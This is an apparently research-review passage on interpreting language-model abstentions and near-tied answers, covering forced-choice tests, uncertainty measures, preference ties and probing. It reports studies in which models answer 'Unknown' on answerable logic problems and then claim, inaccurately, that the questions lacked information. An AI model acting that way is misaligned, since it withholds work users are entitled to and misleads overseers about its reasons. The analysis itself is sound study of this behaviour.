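Each time a model abstained on a logic problem, Ling and colleagues continued the conversation and demanded "True" or "False". The models were right 66.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and problem set. The lowest, for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

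To estimate how often the models had known the answer, Ling and colleagues assume that a model knows a share $\alpha$ of the answers and flips a coin for the rest:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}, \qquad \alpha = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

An accuracy of 66% gives a known share of 32%, but very different collections of problems would produce the same average, as in these three invented cases.

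| Splits behind the abstentions | Forced accuracy | Share of exact ties |
|---|---|---|
| 32% of answers known, the rest tied | 66% | 68% |
| A 66/34 lean toward the right answer on every problem | 66%, if the model samples its replies | 0% |
| A firm answer to every problem, right on 66% and wrong on 34% | 66% | 0% |

The average accuracy still limits how many problems can be tied. A forced answer to an exactly tied true-or-false question should be right half the time, so if a share $T$ of the problems are tied, accuracy can't exceed $1 - T/2$. With an accuracy of 66%, at most 68% can be exact ties. The model could reach that accuracy by leaning mildly toward the right answer on more than 32% of the problems, rather than by knowing the answers to 32% of them, as Ling and colleagues suppose.

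The result therefore shows that the forced choices were not all exact ties, but whether they could all have been near ties depends on the decoding method. Under sampling, a model with a 55/45 split is right at most 55% of the time, so an average of 66% can't come entirely from near ties at a tolerance of 0.10. Under greedy decoding, 51/49 splits could score 66% if the leading answer was right in two thirds of them. Ling and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but they report that only Gemini's service, of the three they used, applied the setting.

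None of this shows whether a particular abstention involved a tie, because accuracy doesn't measure how the model splits its probability between the answers. A model can put most of its probability on a wrong answer, and a tied model will be right half the time by luck. To find out, the investigator has to force an answer to that question many times in separate conversations, count the replies and apply the test for a near tie.

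Besides removing an option, the follow-up message told the model to pay more attention and said that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors", which ruled out the main reason for answering "Unknown". The model also got a second attempt with its earlier reasoning still in the conversation. Its forced answers may therefore be better than the ones it would have given at the start.

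The original two runs allow a rough check. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points while 34.5% of replies became "Unknown". If the option had no net effect on accuracy on the other problems, the models had originally been right on about 57% of the problems on which they later abstained. By the same formula, we can conclude only that at least about 15% of these problems weren't exact ties.

### Self-reports, reasoning and internal layers

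In another follow-up, Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult and they had given up, or because the question was objectively unanswerable due to insufficient information. The models chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, even though every problem had an answer.

Ling and colleagues see a gap between the models' abilities and their self-reports, but the second choice is almost a definition of "Unknown" in a logic problem, so a model that picks it is repeating its earlier answer. Neither choice mentioned two equally likely answers or an effect of the prompt, so these self-reports can't help identify a tie.

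Ling and colleagues had a separate language model classify each chain of the models' written reasoning by whether it supported the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 points, but the share of chains that didn't point to the correct answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%. They take this as a sign that the models often reason their way to an answer and then replace it with "Unknown".

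The evidence is weaker for the problems on which the models abstained. On those problems, 40.6% of the chains pointed to the correct answer, 37.4% to the opposite answer and 22.1% to neither. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this is statistically no better than an even split between right and wrong. Because the split is calculated across problems, it doesn't mean that the two answers were tied on any one of them.

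One of Ling and colleagues' examples shows how the classifier can mislead. The premises imply that Jack is human, and that he is either a human or a phone. If "either" rules out being both, the claim "Jack is an iPhone" is false. GPT-5.4-nano concluded in its reasoning only that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone, and it answered "Uncertain". The classifier labeled this reasoning as support for "False", and Ling and colleagues treat the case as a correct conclusion lost in the final answer. But the reasoning never ruled out that Jack was an iPhone, so it supported "Uncertain".

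Ling and colleagues also examined three versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B with a logit lens, which applies the model's output head to an earlier layer to see which tokens are already most probable there. At each of 33 layers, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "UNKNOWN" to the combined probability of the two answers. Adding the "UNKNOWN" option raised this value sharply only in the last eight layers. At the final layer, it rose by 11.7 for the version trained on example instructions and replies, 5.4 for the base model and 0.6 for the version trained only by reinforcement learning.

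Some increase in abstention is expected because the new prompt lists "UNKNOWN" as a permitted reply and the old one didn't. The large difference between the base and instruction-trained versions is better evidence that instruction training contributes to the effect. In the Gemma family, instruction-trained models also abstained more than base models at the two smallest sizes, but the difference nearly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

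Like the commit-abstain margin, the layer measurements can't show whether the two answers are tied, because they add the answers together before comparing them with abstaining. Ling and colleagues note that they didn't read a "true" or "false" verdict from the middle layers. The idea that these layers preserve the correct answer is an inference, based partly on the forced answers.

### Biases in forced answers

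When a model has to choose, one answer can clearly lead even if the question has no determined answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models a ranking that contained ties and asked whether a certain item was among the top $k$. For example, if items tie for places 9 to 12, the ranking doesn't determine whether one of them is in the top 10. The table shows the models' replies when they could answer "uncertain" and when they could answer only "yes" or "no".

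| Model | Uncertain / yes / no | Yes / no, without "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 / 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 / 70 / 0 | 90 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 / 37 / 0 | 90 / 10 |

Almost all the "uncertain" replies became "yes". These forced replies show that the candidate answers weren't tied in the output distribution, but not that the model had found a reason for "yes" in the ranking or that its "uncertain" replies had been unjustified.

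GPT-5.2 already leaned this way when "uncertain" was available. It answered "yes" on 37% of runs and never answered "no", so its conditional split was 100 to 0. In this experiment, the forced split matched the conditional split fairly well, but both matched poorly with what the ranking implied.

The models may have answered "yes" because they had already listed the item, rather than from a general preference for "yes". The forced version also asked the model to list the top items first, so Hosseini and colleagues had changed two things at once. When they asked for a list without naming any item, GPT-5.2 included the whole tied group 60% of the time. In the forced version, which named an item, every model included the group at least 90% of the time.

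Reversing the question would distinguish these explanations. A model that favours "yes" would also say "yes" when asked whether the item was outside the top 10, while a model that includes tied items would say "no". An investigator can apply the same check to a true-or-false question by asking about the conclusion in half of the runs and its negation in the other half, and to lettered options by swapping their order.

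Offering the option to abstain can distort the result in the opposite direction. Hosseini and colleagues also gave models up to 150 pairwise comparisons, such as "a is preferred to b", and asked which of two items ranked higher. When a chain of comparisons linked the items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly every time in free text, but 33% of the time in a multiple-choice format that included "not enough information to decide". When no chain linked the items, it never correctly abstained in free text, but did so nearly 100% of the time in the multiple-choice format.

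So a multiple-choice format doesn't reliably prevent unnecessary abstention, even though Ling and colleagues found a small effect on exam questions. Models don't always overuse such options, either. When Hosseini and colleagues asked models to pick a valid allocation from a list, no model chose "none of the above" if a valid one was present. The effect varies so much by task that the investigator has to measure it on questions like the one that produced the abstention.

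These comparison problems also show how a model can wrongly answer "can't tell" without a tie between its candidate answers. With 150 comparisons and a chain of nine items, GPT-5.2 was right only 17% of the time in free text. Hosseini and colleagues attribute such errors to an incomplete search, after which the model declares the two items incomparable. On that explanation, the model stopped searching too early and didn't weigh two answers and find them equal.

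### Forced choices about opinions and values

Questions about opinions and values rarely have a correct answer to check a forced reply against, so researchers disagree about whether forcing a choice reveals a model's preferences or creates them.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) argues against forcing models to choose an answer. It studies the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

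Without such a prompt, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95% included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63% contained arguments for both sides. But 22% contained arguments for one side only, so a model may still favour an answer when its reply disclaims any opinion.

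Telling models to choose an option didn't always work. Two versions of GPT-4 almost never picked one, even when the prompt said that the user would lose their job otherwise. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added threats. A model may have an answer but withhold it on policy grounds, so a continued refusal isn't evidence of a tie.

When models did comply, their answers often changed with the wording, so testing only one wording could have made an unstable answer look like a settled opinion. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 14.

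Röttger and colleagues also asked these two models to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. The majority answer changed on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, always from agreement to disagreement. If the wording had only added random noise, some answers should have changed the other way. Either the multiple-choice format favoured agreement or the free-text format favoured disagreement, but the comparison doesn't show which. They advise testing models in the setting that matters and limiting any claim about opinions to that setting. The models date from 2023, so the rates may be out of date, but the advice doesn't depend on the rates.

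Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, defend forced choice as a way to measure preferences. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply, and showed each pair in both orders. For most experiments they asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They then fitted a model that gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

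$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Equal average utilities give a probability of one half.

For some pairs, the models picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way to express indifference when no neutral reply is available. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns a constant "A" into a 50/50 split. Utilities fitted to these averages predicted the models' other choices much better than those fitted without averaging.

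The improved fit is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that the constant letter means the model is indifferent. Averaging would also help if the letter came from an ordinary position bias that appears when the preference between the outcomes is weak, as Park and Lee found in exam questions.

Averaging over both orders also makes a real preference look smaller, and a strong enough position bias can hide it almost completely. If listing an outcome first multiplies its odds by 99, a 70/30 preference averages to about 51/49. Even an exact 50/50 average could mean the model has no basis for comparing the outcomes, which is different from valuing them equally.

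Mazeika and colleagues also report that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when the researchers changed the language, the spelling and punctuation, the phrasing of the question, the option labels or the surrounding text. The whole ranking is therefore unlikely to be due only to the particular prompt used. But none of the five changes added a neutral reply.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how adding a neutral option affects the disputed finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. They compared 11 countries in pairs, in both directions and with three trials each. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

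Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking results largely from how the question is asked. In a separate test of survey questions about public issues, reversing the order of the response scale, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Their evidence on lives is also limited because it covers one model and averages ratings on a scale, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for lives in another. Khan and colleagues accept that stable preferences may exist in narrower circumstances and don't claim that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

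The two results are compatible. When GPT-4o was offered a neutral option, it chose it almost every time, so the replies don't show how it would split between the countries when it does pick one. "No preference" could reflect a real balance, or training to say that all lives have equal value. Mazeika and colleagues would expect direct statements not to reveal such preferences, since they hold that the exchange rates become evident only when many choices are analysed together. Their case would be stronger if the forced ranking also predicted what the model does in tasks where it can decline to choose. Unless it does, the two results only describe how GPT-4o answers with and without a requirement to favour one country.

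## Ignorance, conflicting evidence and several correct answers

A 50/50 split shows that a model gives two answers equal probability, but not why. Four quite different situations can produce one:

- **No evidence.** Asked whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, a model has nothing to go on.
- **Conflicting evidence.** Frédéric Chopin's baptismal record puts his birth on 22 February 1810, but he and his family gave the date as 1 March.
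- **Two correct answers.** Anyone asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* can say Elsa or Anna.
- **An ambiguous question.** "Who won the tennis US Open in 2024?" could mean the men's singles, which Jannik Sinner won, or the women's, which Aryna Sabalenka won.

The best reply also differs between these questions. The model should abstain on the question about stars, give both dates for Chopin, name either princess, and ask which tennis event the user means.

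### Balance and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how far the evidence favours a conclusion from how much evidence there is, which he called the weight of the argument. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but on his account it always adds weight. He compares two urns. We know that the first holds equal numbers of black and white balls, but we don't know the proportions in the second. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the weight is greater for the first.

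In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence*, the philosopher James Joyce (2005) distinguishes the weight of evidence from its balance and connects weight with stability. The more evidence a probability is based on, the less it should move when new data arrive. If someone knows nothing about a coin and treats every bias as equally likely, their probability of heads is 1/2, and a single head raises it to 2/3. After 500 heads and 500 tails, their probability is again 1/2, but one more head raises it only to 0.5005.

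Ignorance and conflicting evidence differ in weight even when the balance is the same. Questions with two correct answers don't fit this scheme, because evidence for Elsa isn't evidence against Anna, so an even split between them may involve no doubt.

### Suspending judgment and a credence of one half

Jane Friedman (2013), in *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief*, argues that suspending judgment about a claim does not require a credence (a degree of belief) of one half. Someone with no evidence about a claim may suspend judgment about it. Suppose they do this for ten independent claims and give each a credence of one half. Their credence that all ten are true should then be about 0.001. They have no evidence about this combined claim either, so they may suspend judgment about it too, despite the low credence. If so, treating an abstention as suspended judgment does not establish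 a credence of one half.

One reply is that the person should disbelieve the combined claim, since it is almost certainly false. This is less convincing for a lottery, because many people who know that a ticket has a one in a thousand chance of winning would still decline to say, before the draw, that it will lose. Another reply represents suspended judgment as a range of credences, such as 0.1 to 0.9, and a third is that the person has no credence at all. Either of these last two may be right about people, but neither fits a language model's output, because softmax gives every token exactly one positive probability.

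A credence of one half doesn't require suspended judgment either. Someone who knows a coin is fair can say so, and has nothing more to find out before the toss. If Friedman is right, a model's abstention could express suspended judgment in the full sense with almost any conditional split among its candidate answers.

### Why probabilities don't record weight

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the output distribution can't distinguish ignorance from several correct answers. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$, which is spread out when a question has several correct answers. The total uncertainty is then

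$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The first term on the right, called aleatoric uncertainty, is the entropy of the true distribution, which no amount of learning can remove. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

If a model splits 50/50 between A and B and both are equally correct, the second term, the divergence from the truth, is zero. If only A is correct, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The model's output is the same in both cases, so nothing calculated from the output alone can distinguish them. The proof covers every output distribution over any number of answers. A lopsided split can be further from the truth than a tie. If A and B are equally correct and the model gives them 97% and 3%, the divergence is 1.08.

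An obvious place to look for the missing weight is in the logits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, propose this. They imagine one question that a model met three times in training, with answers a, b and c, and another that it met 3,000 times with the same three answers. The probabilities could be equal in both cases, but they expect the logits to be higher in the second. They treat the $K$ highest logits $\alpha_k$ as amounts of evidence and define epistemic uncertainty as

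$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

High logits on several tokens would then mean that the model has learned more than one suitable answer, and low logits on every token that it has learned none.

The trouble is that adding a constant to every logit leaves every probability unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+c}}{\sum_s e^{z_s+c}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

In an example from Ma and colleagues, logits of 20 and 18 produce the same 88 to 12 split as logits of 30 and 28. Their formula, however, gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. Two models could therefore give identical replies to every question and get different scores for how much they know.

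They reply that training restrains the logits, and they rewrite the standard training loss as a loss used in evidence-based models plus terms that limit the size of the logits. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The total loss stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount, so the other parts of the rewritten loss must offset any change in one part. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability minus its target. These slopes sum to zero, so the loss itself doesn't push the logits' common level up or down.

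The overall level of the logits could still vary with familiarity as a side effect of training, because the same weights produce both that level and the differences between tokens. But each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by the whole vocabulary, so that constant is the only information the logits add to the probabilities.

The experiments are somewhat encouraging. In six Llama models, Ma and colleagues' score distinguished right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA better than token entropy, the next best method, by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. In a second test, closer to the present problem, the models labelled the emotions in tweets, which can have more than one correct label. They gave a second label only when the measured epistemic uncertainty was low, and this rule beat the best alternative by 1.6 to 11.4 points. But the score also depends on differences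 between the logits, so the gains don't show that the common level is informative. A direct check would be to subtract each position's average logit and test whether the score still does better.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies this idea to commercial models that don't reveal their logits, by having a second model reproduce their replies and reading that model's logits. These logits are even weaker evidence, because the replies carry no information about the level shared by all the original model's logits. Raw logits give at best a hint of why candidate answers are nearly tied, so the investigator has to ask the model further questions.

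### Clarifying the question

If the question is ambiguous, adding the missing detail should break the tie. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) collects a model's answers under several clarifications of a question and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of ambiguity.

In the tennis example, suppose the model gives Sinner 95% when the question specifies the men's singles and Sabalenka 95% when it specifies the women's. Averaging the two distributions gives an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. The average entropy within each version is only 0.20, so the difference, 0.49, comes from the choice of reading. If the model had stayed at 50/50 on each version, the difference would have been zero, and the question's ambiguity would not have explained the tie.

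A language model can write the clarifications. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) used one to rewrite 2,002 questions from AmbigQA, a set in which human annotators marked questions with more than one reading. The model was prompted to add conditions or explanations without answering the question or changing its intent, and to return the question unchanged if it found no ambiguity. These restrictions matter because a careless clarification can give the answer away. "Who won the women's singles?" only specifies the event, but "Which Belarusian won?" adds evidence about the winner and would break a tie that came from ignorance. Similarly, if adding "according to his baptismal record" to a question about when Chopin was born breaks a tie, that doesn't show the original question was ambiguous.

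Ambiguity may produce near ties less often than one would expect. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models often consistently answer just one reading of an ambiguous question. In its tests of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, measured uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model got wrong. By contrast, correct replies looked more uncertain when a question had several correct answers. The confidence that some models stated in words was a better indicator of ambiguity, so asking a model directly whether a question has more than one reading may help.

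### Supplying one of the answers

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to test the weight of evidence behind a model's split between answers, by putting one candidate answer into the prompt and checking whether the probabilities change. The test is based on the idea that if a question has several correct answers, learning one of them shouldn't change the probabilities of the others. A model that knows the answers should therefore keep roughly the same split after seeing one, while a model that is guessing may adopt whatever answer the prompt contains.

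With two candidates, the test goes as follows:

1. Ask the question many times in separate conversations and calculate the conditional split.
2. Ask it again with a sentence such as "One answer to this question is A", and calculate the split.
3. Do the same with B in place of A.
4. Measure how strongly the second answer depends on the one supplied.

The usual measure for the last step is the mutual information,

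$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i)\,P(j \mid i)\,\ln\frac{P(j \mid i)}{\sum_k P(k)\,P(j \mid k)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the original probability of answer $i$ and $P(j \mid i)$ is the probability of $j$ after the prompt supplies $i$. It is zero if the supplied answer makes no difference. Here are three invented models that all start from 50/50.

| Behaviour | Split of A to B after supplying A | Split of A to B after supplying B | Mutual information |
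|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its split | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 |
| Adopts the supplied answer | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 0.37 |
| Avoids repeating the supplied answer | 10 / 90 | 90 / 10 | 0.37 |

In the second row, for example, the pairs A–A and B–B each have probability 0.45, and the two mixed pairs each have probability 0.05. The sum is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or 0.37.

The last two models get the same score for opposite reasons. A model that switches from Elsa to Anna after the prompt mentions Elsa is probably treating the question as a request for another name, and it has clearly learned both answers. The investigator should therefore look at the direction of the change as well as the total.

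A stable split also doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is correct, because strong evidence on both sides should keep the split stable just as two correct answers do. Asking about each candidate in a separate conversation can distinguish these cases. "Is Elsa a princess in *Frozen*?" and the same question about Anna should both get a yes. If a model has learned the Chopin records, its answers should describe each date as disputed rather than accept both.

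Movement is also ambiguous, because some models adopt a suggested answer even when they can answer correctly without it. One control is to supply an absurd answer to an easy question. If that moves the model as much as supplying B does, the movement measures suggestibility and is only weak evidence about B.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the same steps to computer programs, using three samples and prompts that contain at most one earlier reply. It notes that this calculation needs the model's actual probabilities, and that treating all sampled replies as equally likely isn't enough. For short answers, probabilities estimated from repeated sampling can be used instead.

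### Questions with several known answers

Checking the tests requires questions whose correct answers are known, so Tomov and colleagues built two sets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often each correct answer occurred in Wikipedia together with key words from the question. When the question asked for an essential component of the fire triangle, heat occurred 31 times, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, a nearly even three-way split. When it asked for a princess in *Frozen*, Elsa occurred 188 times and Anna 91.

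They then scored how well each uncertainty measure ranked questions by how far the model's distribution diverged from the true one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range over six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one correct answer per question.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
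| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Supplying an answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probe of internal activations (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The method designed for questions with several answers did about as well as ordinary entropy, and neither did much better than chance on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues say the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading context.

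The scores may exaggerate the failure, though, because the true distribution measures how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always correct, so it isn't ignorant in the ordinary sense. Yet its divergence is about 0.89 under the rule that gives a missing answer a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for a model that splits evenly between the two princesses. Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions in two other bodies of text, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. The proof that one can't tell from an output distribution what caused its spread doesn't depend on the counts.

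In the models trained to follow instructions, entropy fell to zero on most questions, even when several answers were correct. The lack of a tie in such a model is therefore weak evidence that a question has only one right answer. This is compatible with the finding in *Why Don't You Know?* that several correct answers raise uncertainty, because a rise on a minority of questions can raise the average.

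Semantic entropy also scored lower on MAQA* with a larger model, falling from 0.69 for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 with 27 billion. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often don't know any correct answer and scatter their guesses, so a wide spread indicates ignorance. Larger models know more of the answers, and on the questions with the widest range of correct answers, high entropy tended to go with lower error.

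An investigator can allow for this by testing the model on control questions, including questions from the same field with two known correct answers and obscure questions with one. If near ties are common in the first group and rare in the second, a near tie on a new question is some evidence that it has two correct answers. Without such controls, the entropy alone could reflect either ignorance or two correct answers.

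### Indifference and incomparability

Preference questions often have no correct answer, but an even split still has more than one explanation. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (Hamadi and Kaci, 2019), a paper on French university admissions, gives the standard definitions of indifference and incomparability. If $A \succeq B$ means "A is at least as preferred as B", then someone is indifferent between A and B when both $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq A$ hold, and the two are incomparable when neither holds.

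*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes how indifference and conflict can arise in a person who has several priorities. If a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, no priority gives a reason to spare one over the other, so the person is indifferent. If it will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, the person is conflicted, because one priority strongly favours family and another strongly favours saving more people. A forced choice can produce an arbitrary answer in both cases, and the usual statistical models of choice treat the resulting inconsistency as noise. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision made it possible to learn their preferences with considerably fewer questions.

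Philosophers and economists use a small improvement to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options. If someone was indifferent, putting a banknote inside the sandwich should make them prefer to spare it. Adding one more stranger to the 1,000 is likely to leave that choice as hard as before. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?*, base this kind of distinction on observed choices. Indifferent options are interchangeable in comparisons with other options, but options that a person can't rank against each other may not be.

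A language model's choices are random, so the test needs a yardstick. Suppose that a model splits 50/50 between A and B, and that it chooses an improved version, A⁺, over A in 90% of runs. If it chooses by comparing one score $\theta$ per option through a logistic function $\sigma$, then A and B have equal scores and

$$P(A^+ \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\theta_{A^+}-\theta_B) = \sigma(\theta_{A^+}-\theta_A) = P(A^+ \text{ over } A)$$

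The model should therefore also choose A⁺ over B 90% of the time. If it does so in only 10 of 20 runs, simple indifference is very hard to defend, since a true rate of 90% would produce 10 or fewer such choices about 7 times in a million. The investigator should also swap the order of the options, and should first check that the model prefers A⁺ to A, because the test depends on that preference.

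A split that stays at 50/50 when A⁺ replaces A still doesn't establish incomparability. The model could rank A far above B in half the runs and far below B in the other half. A⁺ would then beat A in every run but beat B in only half of them.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) find evidence of such mixtures. They made seven open-weight models choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: judging which joke is funnier, which person an out-of-control car should hit, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented each pair in both orders, with four wordings of the prompt. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Cycles like this were too strong for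 a single ranking with random noise to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

They then fitted a statistical model with several rankings. In each ranking, the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of choices that amount to a coin flip. They included this term because models often refuse hard comparisons or say that they are picking at random. An even split can thus come from equal scores, from coin flips or from rankings that disagree, and only the pattern across many pairs can separate them.

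On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9. One ranking was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The highest counts are the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the method became less accurate with five rankings.

Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. It took about 4.9 rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations, where only one ordering is correct, and 2.4 for the car dilemmas. The city result presumably reflects patchy knowledge. Chawla and colleagues say the choices only look *as if* they came from several orderings, and they mention other possible explanations, such as comparisons on more than one dimension. Unequal noise is another possible explanation. The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own variance, and an outcome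 with a very large variance will split close to 50/50 with almost anything, including A⁺. The small-improvement test can therefore be strong evidence against indifference, but it leaves other explanations besides incomparability.

### Committed answers without evidence

Tests suggest that models do not always abstain when they have no basis for an answer, so a committed answer does not show that the evidence favoured any answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The share of questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all in one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none in MediQ, a medical set.

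Larger Llama models abstained hardly any more than smaller ones. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two models compared with their ordinary counterparts. These reasoning models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer even after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. For some tests, the researchers deleted the facts from a mathematics problem and left only the final question, so no evidence remained that could favour a particular number. A system prompt encouraging abstention helped. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

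Medical multiple-choice questions are a harsher test, because a researcher can remove the correct option and leave only wrong ones. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that the abstention rate then depended on the wording of the abstaining option. It was 25% when the option was an admission of not knowing and 20% when it was a request for help, and average abstention with the request for help was lower than random choice would produce. Abstaining was correct under both wordings, and the evidence about the patient was the same.

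In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from the options, added "I abstain", and described the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. Without the question, a model has no evidence about the patient, so any preference among the remaining options must come from something else, such as their wording, their position or how often each diagnosis or treatment appears in the training data.

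An investigator can learn more about a near tie by showing the model the two candidates without the question and measuring the split. If the split is 50/50 both with and without the question, the question may have had no effect. If the model favours A by 80 to 20 without the question but is evenly split with it, the question has moved the model towards B, which makes plain ignorance a less likely explanation for the tie.

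## Tracing an abstention to causes inside the model

Changing the prompt can show what makes a model abstain, but not how the model reaches that decision. With the model's weights, researchers can look for the cause in its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They use decoding, steering and ablation for this, and a positive result means something different for each method.

In decoding, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether, for example, a question has an answer. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. If the model then abstains more or less often, the vector can influence abstention at that strength, but it may have no such influence when nobody is steering. Ablation removes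 part of the model. If abstention changes, it depended on that part in some way, but the removal also changes the input to every later layer.

These methods can detect a tie only if the researcher compares two candidate answers, but most experiments so far compare answering with abstaining.

### Low confidence as a cause

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether low confidence causes abstention. They rewrote SimpleQA questions to have four answer options and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (marked as correct), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

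The experiment had four phases:

1. The model answered with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of its chosen answer, after temperature scaling, and asked it separately how confident it was.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.
3. The researchers steered Gemma towards or away from confidence.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold.

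In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 566 questions, or 56.6%. It answered 637 questions correctly in phase 1 and 300 in phase 2. If its answers to the questions it still attempted were unchanged, then in phase 1 it had correctly answered 337 of the 566 questions it later declined, or 60%. The table shows the same calculation for the other models. The last column gives the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

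| Model | Right in phase 1 | Right in phase 2 | Abstained in phase 2 | Implied phase 1 accuracy on declined questions | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 56.6% | 60% | 77% |
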